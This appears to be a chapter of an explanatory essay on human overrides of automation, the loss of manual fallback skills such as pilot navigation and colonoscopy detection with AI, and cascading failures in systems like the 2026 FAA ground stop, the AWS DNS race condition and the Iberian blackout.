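Suppose an automated system acts correctly in 1,000 real emergencies, and people wrongly override 5 per cent of those actions, or 50. They also override 80 per cent of its false activations. If there are 10 false activations, the override prevents 8 mistakes and causes 50. If there are 200, it prevents 160 and still causes 50, so it is worth having if the two kinds of mistake do equal harm, which in practice they seldom do. Nobody knows these rates well for rare emergencies, which is a reason to keep an override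 unless there is strong evidence against it.

A rule can also allow an override only under certain conditions. After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear regulator told operators to leave emergency injection running until specified readings showed that the coolant was safely below boiling point. They could still stop the pumps, but a rising water level was no longer a sufficient reason.

### Designing a machine that yields

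A cut-out should work even if the automation's software has failed, so it needs its own wiring or mechanism. A stop message to an AI agent does not meet this standard if the agent has to process it first. The cut-out should also leave people the tools they need afterwards. If the Ethiopian crew had had a switch that disconnected MCAS but kept the thumb switches working, they could have trimmed electrically. Designers should test the whole sequence under the conditions in which people will take over, including using the hand wheel at high speed.

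People should be able to see which system is moving a control and whether their own input will prevail. Where they can't, Barshi and colleagues suggest a conspicuous mode display, an alert or training. It would be better still if the same action worked in every mode, since a pilot in trouble will probably do what has worked before. Jalaeian and colleagues advise designers to make technology no more assertive than it needs to be and to have it defer to people. A ground-collision avoidance system should therefore act late and briefly, but without waiting for permission.

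Automation that can repeat an action needs a limit on its total effect as well as on each repetition. If a person reverses the same action twice, the machine could stop and report the conflict. That rule would have stopped MCAS early in the Lion Air flight, but it would be wrong for emergency cooling, where the operator may be mistaken and stopping is dangerous. A cooling system should keep running and show what evidence would justify switching it off.

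People need confirmation from the process itself that a command has worked. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel went out when the control system commanded the relief valve to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators took the light to mean that it was shut. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but they discounted this because the valve had been leaking before the accident. A position sensor on the valve or a flow meter in the pipe would have given better evidence. More than two hours into the accident, a newly arrived supervisor had a backup valve closed, and the pressure in the reactor began to rise.

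## Keeping the ability to work without the automation

Once people have taken control from an automated component, they have to do its work themselves or bring the system to a safe state. A manual fallback is the people, skills, tools and procedures needed to do either. An organisation can have a good override but no fallback. *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, an opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, describes how this happens. If operators no longer practise a task and have lost their other sources of information, switching off the AI system only removes something they depend on.

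Three different losses can leave an organisation without a fallback:

- Hand skill, such as keeping an aircraft level or steering an endoscope.
- The thinking that goes with it, such as knowing where the aircraft is and which instrument is wrong.
- The tools, staff and records of the older method.

People can lose the procedures for working without automation even when they still have the skills. In April 2024, Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu, Estonia, for a month because of GPS interference. Its pilots could have landed by other means, but the airport had no suitable approach procedure that worked without GPS.

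### What airline pilots keep

Bainbridge expected operators to lose both their manual skill and their knowledge of the process. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested the two separately with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged about 17,800 flight hours. In a NASA simulator, the pilots flew with the autopilot, by hand with a flight director showing which way to steer, and by hand without one. They also had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer. Finally, the researchers secretly disabled the system that announces instrument faults and introduced three such faults.

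The 16 pilots still flew well by hand, although only 2 of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. During the arrival, they missed 4 of 48 speed targets by more than 10 knots on autopilot, and 7 of 48 by hand without the flight director. The difference was not statistically significant. They had more trouble with a busier manoeuvre, breaking off a landing and climbing away, where they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

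They did worse at the tasks that require more thought:

| Task | Result among the 16 pilots |
|---|---|
| Tune a radio beacon | 15 succeeded |
| Set the final course to the runway | 4 failed to |
| Identify the point for breaking off the landing | 7 were wrong by at least 2 nautical miles |
| Stay above the minimum height | 3 went below it |
| Fly the published heading after breaking off | 6 failed to |
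| Deal with a false altimeter | 13 diagnosed it, but 12 left their assigned height |
| Deal with a false heading | 9 diagnosed it, and 6 left their assigned heading |
| Deal with false airspeed readings | 15 diagnosed them, but 15 set off the stall warning |

Only one pilot navigated without a mistake. The others mostly remembered how to work the radio equipment but lost track of where they were or what came next. Half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before they resolved the airspeed fault, which resembled the one on Air France 447.

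Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much anyone's skills had declined. For evidence of decline, they rely on a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots kept their hand skills, but their memory for procedures and similar mental skills deteriorated significantly. Casner and colleagues' simulator test was also harder than an airline flight in one respect, because the second pilot carried out orders but offered no advice.

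The pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time when the autopilot was flying and 7 per cent when they flew by hand without the flight director. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots could preserve their mental skills by actively following what the automation does. The correlation fits that idea, but attentive people may simply be better navigators.

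### Doctors who use AI on some days

Colonoscopy provides a comparison over time. Doctors use a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres switched the software on or off according to the date, so the same 19 doctors continued to do some examinations without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of unassisted examinations (145 of 648) in the three months afterwards. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

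These doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they probably hadn't forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. If so, the fall was at least partly due to reduced attention, which might recover quickly.

The software may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 (including those with AI) in the second, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different kinds of patient. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The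 use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against blaming AI alone.

Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before they began using it. In trials, such software had raised the rate by an average of about 8 percentage points, so perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that some trials exaggerated the gain because the doctors in them had already become worse at finding adenomas unaided after using AI.

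*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such fall in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the proportion of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

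| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last phases. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain almost vanished once the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each examination, because some doctors with low detection rates did few examinations in the last phase. But the study could have missed a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 per cent.

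Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and the Norwegian paper points out that they measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any harm may therefore be temporary. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study, so it gives no reason to treat the effect as established. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a separate long-term study, is reassuring, as its title suggests.

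### Skills that people never acquire

A beginner who starts with AI may never acquire the skill that an experienced doctor could lose, and would then need a full course of training rather than a refresher.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. More than half had at least seven years' coding experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that would write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

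The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to check a machine's work. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

Scores seemed to depend on how participants used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use in the screen recordings. Average scores ranged from 65 to 86 per cent in the three patterns where participants asked the assistant for explanations or about concepts, and from 24 to 39 per cent in the three where they left more of the work to it. But participants chose their own approach, so the better scores may reflect greater interest or ability. The researchers had also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which probably encouraged delegation.

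Other experiments point to the same distinction. Contractor and Reyes's experiment with 211 people, summarised in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), had the opposite overall result to Shen and Tamkin's. Access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant write text lost their gains when they no longer had the assistant. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) likewise found that later performance on logic puzzles depended more on how much people kept reasoning independently than on how often they asked for help.

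These effects may not last. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), a randomised experiment, 354 people working on fractions did worse and persisted less once they lost the assistant, but they were tested immediately after losing it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results do not by themselves establish durable skill loss. Training with AI can also help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report better later results from doctors who had trained with it, although the study included only six doctors.

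An employer may not notice that a beginner has failed to learn. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, points out that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work even if only one of them has acquired the skill. He followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site and compared them with entrants to supervised, in-person contests that ban AI. The patterns suggest that these contests admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it instead of practising. An employer that wants to know whether its staff could take over from the automation should therefore test them without it.

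### Restoring power by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of the computers at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. They opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Some operators watched the cursor move across their screens and could not stop it. The attackers also wiped computers and corrupted the devices that carried commands to many of the substations, so operators could not simply close the breakers again from the control rooms.

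The distributors sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the breakers still had working local controls and the crews knew how to use them. The distributors had added remote control to older equipment without removing the manual method. The attackers had also left the lines and breakers intact, so each substation needed only a few simple actions. For months afterwards, the distributors ran parts of their networks with limited automation, which required more staff.

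A ransomware attack on 3 June 2024 disabled the systems of Synnovis, the company that runs laboratories for hospitals in south-east London. The laboratories could still test some blood, but staff had to print the results and porters had to carry them to the wards. Matching blood for transfusions took longer, so hospitals used more type O, which is safe for most patients, and the national blood service appealed for donors.

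The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. In June 2025, one of them said a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result was among the contributing factors.

The hospitals' fallback was far too slow. An operator has to close a breaker only once, but every blood sample needs its own label, result and delivery. Laboratories that handle thousands of samples a day can no longer manage that volume on paper, as in the earlier example of the clerks and their orders. More practice with paper would have helped with the urgent cases but could not have restored the normal volume.

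### Which remedies work, and what they cost

Pilots can practice flying by hand on ordinary flights without extra aircraft or crew, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged this since 2013. But Casner and colleagues think that following a flight director by hand is probably not enough to keep pilots' instrument scanning sharp. Flying by hand also doesn't exercise their navigation skills if the computer still draws the map. To practice both skills, pilots would have to switch off the flight director and the map too, in good weather and light traffic.

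Simulators let pilots practise failures that would be too dangerous in flight. In 1967, a Delta Air Lines DC-8 crashed near New Orleans while its crew practised a landing with two engines at idle. The crash killed 19 people, 13 of them on the ground. Since 2019, US airlines have had to give pilots simulator training in hand-flown arrivals, stalls and unreliable airspeed.

Surprise seems to be important in such training. The pilots in Casner's study who said they had practised puzzling instrument readings dealt with the three faults no better than the others, perhaps because they had rehearsed only a few familiar cases. In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained 20 airline pilots in two groups, one with predictable exercises and one with unpredictable, varied ones. The second group did better in a later surprise test. The study was small, but changing the order and content of exercises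 adds little to the cost of a simulator session. For navigation and diagnosis, Casner and colleagues suggest that cheaper computer-based simulators may be good enough.

Planned operation without the system is the only one of these remedies that tests tools, staff and records together. It could reveal that the paper forms are out of date or that nobody has the key to the substation. Ethan Larsen and colleagues (2018) examined 76 safety reports from periods when hospitals' electronic records were unavailable. In nearly half, staff had not followed the backup procedures or had none to follow. This shows a need for exercises but doesn't measure how much they help. Exercises also slow the service and can cause mistakes, so it makes sense to start with one ward or one function at a quiet time.

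Rotation has weaker support. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of a task, along with regular work without AI. The Polish centres in effect already did this, because doctors performed almost half of the examinations in the second period without AI. If the software did cause the fall in detection, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Rotation can still keep more people familiar with the older method, although work on the unassisted days is slower or less accurate.

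The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that institutions should require people to practice working without the system, instead of leaving it to individuals, and that people who oversee AI should have to show they can override it. A demonstration is better evidence of that ability than a training certificate, but it may not be worth the expense for every skill.

### Which skills are worth keeping

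Practising by hand has a cost even when nothing goes wrong, because people do without the machine's help. Practice is worth having when

f × H × r > c

where f is the number of failures a year, H is the harm from each if people are out of practice, r is the fraction of that harm that practice would prevent, and c is the yearly cost of practice, including any harm it causes.

Suppose a clinic does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and switches off its AI for 100 of them to keep its doctors in practice. If the AI raises detection by 8 percentage points, as the trials suggest, the doctors will miss adenomas in about 8 patients that the AI would have helped them find. Now suppose the software breaks down for a week each year, affecting 20 examinations, and that practice prevents the whole 6-point fall in detection seen in Poland. During the breakdown, the doctors will then find adenomas in 1.2 more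 patients (20 × 0.06) than they would have without practice. By this count, switching off the AI for practice does more harm than good unless the AI is unavailable for more than about 130 examinations a year.

The answer depends on the assumptions. In the Norwegian study, AI brought experienced doctors no detectable benefit, so they would lose little by practising without it. The calculation also leaves out the adenomas that an alert doctor can find when the AI is working but misses them. Practice also matters more for airline pilots, who must keep flying when the automation fails, than for doctors, who can postpone routine examinations until the AI is repaired.

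Better reliability lowers f but can raise H, because the volume of work grows and fewer people remember the old method. Past failures are also a poor guide to deliberate attacks. The 2015 attack was the first publicly confirmed case of hackers causing a blackout, so a Ukrainian distributor estimating f from experience in 2014 would have put it at zero.

People can reasonably give up some skills, such as controlling a jet engine without its digital controller. In other cases a reduced fallback is enough. The US Federal Aviation Administration is closing about a third of its radio navigation beacons but plans to keep about 590, so that an aircraft that loses satellite navigation can reach a suitable airport within 100 nautical miles. None of the 16 pilots in Casner's study practised navigating by such beacons without the flight computer, and nearly all made mistakes when they had to. The remaining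 beacons will be much more useful if airlines also pay for that practice.

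## Failures that spread through connected infrastructure

Power stations, payment systems and control rooms often depend on networks that other organisations run, and their backups may depend on the same networks. A fault can then start somewhere the operators do not monitor, reach their systems within seconds, and disable the tools they would use to respond. By contrast, a radio beacon is a good backup for satellite navigation because the two share almost nothing, so one fault is unlikely to disable both.

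### Complex interaction and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the Three Mile Island accident and concluded that better operators could not eliminate such accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are so tightly coupled that a failure in one quickly affects others.

Complex interaction means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that parts are connected so directly that a disturbance in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. Perrow classified many kinds of organisation by these two properties, including the four in this table.

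| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, visible interactions | Post office | Dam |
| Complex interactions | University | Nuclear power station |

Complex interactions between a system's parts make a failure harder to understand, and tight coupling leaves less time to act on it. In a nuclear power station, operators may have to work out what is wrong from indirect readings while the reactor heats up. If a sorting machine breaks in a post office, everyone can see the problem and the letters can wait.

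Perrow thought that complex interactions and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. Operators facing a strange combination of faults need freedom to investigate and improvise. But when a disturbance spreads in seconds, everyone has to carry out a rehearsed response at once, which requires central control. He doubted that an organisation could do both. He also warned that safety devices add parts, and so create new ways for parts to interact.

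Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, proposed a different account in 2004 that treats safety as a problem of control. Each controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a model of the process and updates it from feedback. An accident can happen when that model is wrong, even if no part is broken. For example, NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its legs shook as they unfolded. Sensors detected the movement, as designed, and the software treated it as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

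Perrow's theory is hard to test. In 1999 Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow had not defined his two properties well enough to measure them, and that the theory covered very few accidents. Perrow himself excluded Chernobyl and Bhopal, which he attributed to more ordinary failures. A plant that runs safely for 40 years doesn't refute the theory, because an accident can be rare and still be inevitable in the long run.

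Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, responded to Perrow's theory by studying organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than it would suggest. On US aircraft carriers they found roughly the mixture Perrow thought impossible: constant training, several people checking the same thing, and a hierarchy that relaxed in emergencies so that whoever knew most could decide. But Scott Sagan (1993) searched the history of US nuclear weapons, which also had an excellent safety record, and found many near-accidents that did not show up in that record.

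The Berkeley group also studied US air traffic control. Leveson and two colleagues argued that its designers had deliberately kept it loosely coupled, with wide gaps between aircraft and separate sectors of airspace. If so, its safety is weak evidence that good management can make a tightly coupled system safe. It is better evidence for building in slack, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to use in November 2026.

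### The US air traffic halt of 13 November 2026

Twenty-two regional centres control long-distance flights over the United States. Boston 25 News' *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights* explains that a controller passes each flight to the next controller's screen before the pilot changes radio contact. The centres therefore need a network that carries radar data and voices over long distances. The contractor L3Harris runs this network for the FAA and was replacing its old copper lines with optical fibre.

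On 13 November, an L3Harris technician was installing a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, when the network began to receive about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that older equipment became unstable, and that radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres. A second site, in Amarillo, Texas, where technicians had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier, also appeared to be sending excess traffic.

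The trouble affected backup lines as well as primary ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). A backup helps much less if one cause can disable both lines. Suppose that each line is down 0.1 per cent of the time. If the two fail independently, both will be down one millionth of the time. If 5 per cent of each line's failures come from a shared cause that also disables the other, both will be down about 50 times as often. (These figures are invented.)

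WOKV's *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* puts the first sign of instability at 15:36 Eastern time. At 15:54 the FAA ordered a ground stop, which kept departing aircraft on the ground. The Korea Times' *US aviation shutdown blamed on L3 Harris installed router* (2026) reports that the FAA did this because it could not identify the root cause. The stop gave the FAA time to diagnose the failure.

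About 3,500 aircraft were already flying. Controllers and pilots landed them safely using the radar feeds and radio frequencies that still worked, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Meanwhile, L3Harris blocked data traffic from El Dorado and Amarillo, which stabilised the network. Technicians also disabled a broadcasting function on the routers that had started the flood and on about 60 similar ones. The FAA lifted the ground stop at 20:15.

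The ground stop was a safe but disruptive fallback. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026) gives a total of more than 18,000 cancellations and over 1.5 million disrupted passengers. The ground stop also worked only because the failure was partial. A ground stop keeps more flights from taking off, but those already in the air still need controllers who can see and talk to them.

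The explanation of the cause changed several times. That evening, the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed old switches and routers and said that the overload had not involved any newly upgraded technology, as the Los Angeles Times' *What caused the national ground stop?* (2026) reported. By the next day, officials were examining the new routers. The main accounts since then are:

| Source | Explanation |
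|---|---|
| L3Harris, 30 November | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent change from copper to fibre made this worse |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose subsidiary Juniper made the new router | The device "functioned as it was configured by the installer" |
| Bryan Bedford, head of the FAA, 1 December | A faulty fibre line stopped the router from configuring itself, and the technician forced the installation through |
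| Duffy, 2 December | L3Harris configured the router wrongly and monitored the network inadequately |

Bedford's testimony is the most detailed. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes him as saying the technician had first tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. When the technician returned on 13 November, he did not realise the main fibre line had a fault. The forced installation flooded a backup copper line with signals, which then spread. Duffy described the result to senators as "a loop of data", according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

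These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a router can work exactly as configured and still overwhelm older equipment. The dispute is mainly about who has to make changes. L3Harris says it has asked the manufacturer for a software modification, while Hewlett Packard Enterprise says nobody has asked it for one. Bedford called his findings preliminary, and MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate. Until that investigation ends, the best-supported explanation is that a bad installation exposed a weakness in the network.

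Officials noted that technicians had installed the same devices at least 68 times before without trouble. That is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because even if one installation in 100 caused an incident, there would be an even chance of completing 68 without any. The FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers, and at that rate about 36 conversions would cause incidents.

The FAA also had difficulty inspecting its own network. Duffy said of the logs from that day, "I can't get the logs because they own it." L3Harris disputes this and says FAA officials began reviewing the logs at its headquarters on 14 November. Whoever is right, an operator should not have to negotiate for evidence after a failure. After a router outage in 2009, the FAA adopted procedures to make network changes safer, but WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*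 quotes Bedford as doubting that they were effective.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, programs in its northern Virginia region lost contact with DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many of Amazon's own services use. Two automatic processes caused the failure, without a person making a change just beforehand as in El Dorado.

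To reach the database, a program looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns a numerical address. Amazon's report on the outage describes how it kept these addresses up to date. One process, the planner, checked which machines were available and wrote plans that listed their addresses. Another, the enactor, put each plan into effect. Amazon ran three independent copies of the enactor so that the work would continue if one failed. Two of them then interfered with each other:

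1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The planner produced many newer plans in the meantime, and enactor B put one of them into effect.
3. Enactor A finally reached the database's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
4. Enactor B began its routine clean-up and deleted plans that were much older than its own, including the one that A had just applied.

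This left the address record empty and prevented any enactor from applying another plan, so the automation could not repair the error. Engineers call this kind of timing error a race condition because the result depends on which process acts first.

Each step makes sense by itself. Leveson's account fits well because enactor A acted on outdated information about the process. Perrow's warning about safety devices also fits, since the race could not have happened with a single enactor. However, if that single enactor had broken down, all updates would have stopped.

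The report gives these times, in Pacific time:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23:48 | The address record is empty, and new connections to the database fail |
| 00:38 | Engineers identify the address record as the cause |
| 01:15 | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair tools that the engineers need |
| 02:25 | Engineers have restored all the addresses by hand |
| 04:14 | They limit the work sent to the system that manages Amazon's servers, and restart parts of it |
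| 05:28 | That system has caught up, and customers can start some new virtual servers |
| 09:36 | Engineers switch off an automatic function that is removing healthy equipment from service |
| 13:50 | New virtual servers work normally |

The manual repair took a little over two and a half hours, but full recovery took more than eleven hours after that. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers relies on the DynamoDB database to renew a lease, a temporary record of control, on each server every few minutes. During the outage the leases gradually expired, and when the database returned, the system tried to renew a huge number at once. Requests waited so long that they timed out, and the system added new attempts to the queue.

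Suppose such a system can handle 1,000 requests a minute, each request expires after 5 minutes, and 100,000 servers need a lease. These figures are invented, and the example leaves out later renewals. Only about the first 5,000 requests will succeed. The system then spends its time on expired requests while their replacements expire in the queue. If engineers instead admit 4,000 requests at a time, each group succeeds in 4 minutes, and all 25 groups finish in 100 minutes. Sending the system fewer requests at a time therefore lets it finish sooner, which is not obvious during an emergency. Amazon acknowledged that it had no established procedure for this situation, and engineers tried several other measures first.

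The outage then caused a problem in the load balancers, which distribute traffic across servers. Health checks ran on new servers before their network connections were ready. The checks kept failing and then passing, so automation repeatedly removed working equipment and put it back. Connection errors fell when engineers turned off the automatic removal. Amazon also disabled the planner and enactors worldwide until it could correct the race condition.

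### The Iberian blackout

Amazon's engineers had hours to find the fault, while grid operators in Spain had less than half a minute between the first large disconnection and the collapse.

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report in 2026. The panel attributed the blackout to a combination of power oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid drops in output, and generators that disconnected one after another.

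A grid has to keep its voltage within limits everywhere, and this depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage.

Shortly after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the network. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines within Spain, but this left lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. Many wind and solar plants could do little to lower it, because Spanish rules had them keep a fixed ratio between reactive power and output instead of responding to the voltage. When such a plant reduced its output, it also absorbed less reactive power. Some conventional power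 stations also absorbed less than the operator expected.

When the voltage gets too high, a generator's protection disconnects it to prevent damage. If the generator was absorbing reactive power, the voltage then rises for its neighbours, and more of them disconnect.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | About 200 megawatts of smaller wind and solar plants disconnect |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, which removes 355 megawatts of generation |
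| 12:33:16 | More than 700 megawatts of solar generation near Badajoz disconnects |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces, with a combined output of over 900 megawatts, begin to disconnect |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The overhead lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish and Portuguese systems have collapsed |

An operator who immediately noticed the problem at the Granada transformer would have had 27 seconds to respond, and one who first noticed the Badajoz disconnection would have had 8. Nobody could have diagnosed a regional voltage problem and corrected it by telephone or computer in that time. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response for this kind of failure.

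The grid's automatic defences were meant to correct a shortage of generation, not rising voltage. As generators disconnected, the frequency fell, and relays cut off customers to balance supply and demand. Cutting off customers also takes load off the lines, which pushes the voltage up further.

The operators could see the oscillations and the rising voltage, but neither showed clearly how close the system was to collapse. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in most of Europe, and generators could disconnect at around 440. A voltage within the limit could therefore be only about 1 per cent below the level at which generators started to disconnect. Operators also had no live view of most rooftop solar panels and other very small generators.

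Even before the final seconds, operators could correct the voltage only slowly. They switched the shunt reactors by hand. According to the Spanish government's report of June 2025, they asked for another conventional power station in the south, but it would have needed about an hour and a half to start. The best chance to prevent the blackout had come the day before, when the grid operator scheduled power stations for voltage control. One of them became unavailable that evening, and the grid operator did not replace it.

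Restarting the grid took far longer than the collapse. Most power stations need outside electricity to start. Crews restored small areas using electricity from France and Morocco and hydroelectric plants that can start on their own, and joined these areas step by step. Portugal's transmission network was back shortly after midnight and Spain's at about four in the morning.

### Single points of failure

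A single point of failure is a part whose loss stops everything that depends on it. When Facebook's internal network went down on 4 October 2021, the engineers who had to repair it also lost many of their tools.

According to Facebook, an engineer issued a command during routine maintenance to measure the capacity of the network between its data centres. The command instead disconnected all of them, and a bug stopped a checking program from blocking it. Facebook's DNS servers then lost contact with the data centres. As designed, they treated this as a sign of a bad connection and stopped announcing their location to the rest of the internet, so nobody could find them even though they still worked.

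Facebook's engineers could not log in remotely because a separate emergency network was also down. The company sent people to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed them. The outage lasted about six hours.

Engineers at CrowdStrike, a US security company, quickly corrected a faulty update but could not deliver the correction to many of the computers it had crashed. On 19 July 2024 the company sent the update to Windows computers that ran its protective software. The update required the software to read a 21st item from a list that supplied only 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million machines, and many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download the corrected file.

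Someone usually had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Encrypted computers also required a recovery key, which some companies had stored on servers that had also crashed. At 10 minutes per machine, the repair would have taken about 1.4 million hours, or a week's work for 35,000 people. Some machines recovered after repeated restarts, so the real total was probably lower. The manual method was simple, as it had been in Ukraine in 2015, but the number of machines made it slow.

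### What operators needed

A dependency map lists each part of a system and what that part needs to work. The map in this table describes an imaginary control room with two networks.

| Part | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Control room | Network A or network B |
| Network A | Cable 1 and the login service |
| Network B | Cable 2 and the login service |
| Login service | The database |

To trace the effects of a failure, an analyst marks the failed part, then marks every part that can no longer get what it needs, repeating the second step until there is nothing new to mark. Suppose a control room needs at least one of two networks, A and B. Network A needs cable 1, and both networks need a login service, which needs a database. If cable 1 fails, network A fails, but the control room can still use network B. If the database fails, the login service fails, then both networks, then the control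 room. The database is a single point of failure for both networks, even though they depend on it only through the login service.

Such a map would have helped Facebook, whose repair tools depended on what they were supposed to repair. It might also have changed how the FAA scheduled maintenance. The agency usually worked on remote sites by day and major facilities by night, which suggests that it expected maintenance at a place like El Dorado to do less harm. But a map goes out of date whenever the system changes, and it shows only which parts depend on each other. It could have shown Amazon that server management depended on the database, but not that two enactors might act in the wrong order.

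Separate access lets engineers reach a failed system without using it. Facebook had a second network for this purpose, but it failed too. Someone has to disconnect the main network, or simulate its loss, and check that the second still works. Separate access also gives attackers another way in, so companies have to protect it without relying on the login system that may have failed.

A way to isolate parts limits how far a failure can spread. Suppose that each failed part causes R further failures on average. If R is less than 1, a single failure leads to an average total of

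1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

failed parts. At R = 0.5 the total is 2, and at R = 0.9 it is 10. If R is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and the failure may spread through the whole network. Reducing R a little can therefore make a large difference when it is close to 1. The model assumes that R stays constant, whereas in Spain each disconnection made the next more likely.

L3Harris took hours to find the two sites that it then isolated. Automatic limits can act sooner, for example by making older routers ignore a neighbour that sends too many connection attempts. The lines between Spain and France disconnected automatically, which protected the rest of Europe's grid but did not save Spain's. Isolating a part also removes the service it provides, such as radio at a blocked site, so engineers should decide beforehand which parts the system can do without.

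Staged releases expose a few machines to a fault before the rest. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1 per cent of the affected computers and waited an hour, the update would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. The company had sent such updates everywhere at once because a slower release leaves customers exposed to new attacks for longer, but it adopted staged releases after the failure. Staging is also less useful against faults that need a rare combination of conditions, as the 68 trouble-free router installations show. Knight Capital had installed its new code in stages, but nobody checked that all eight servers had received it.

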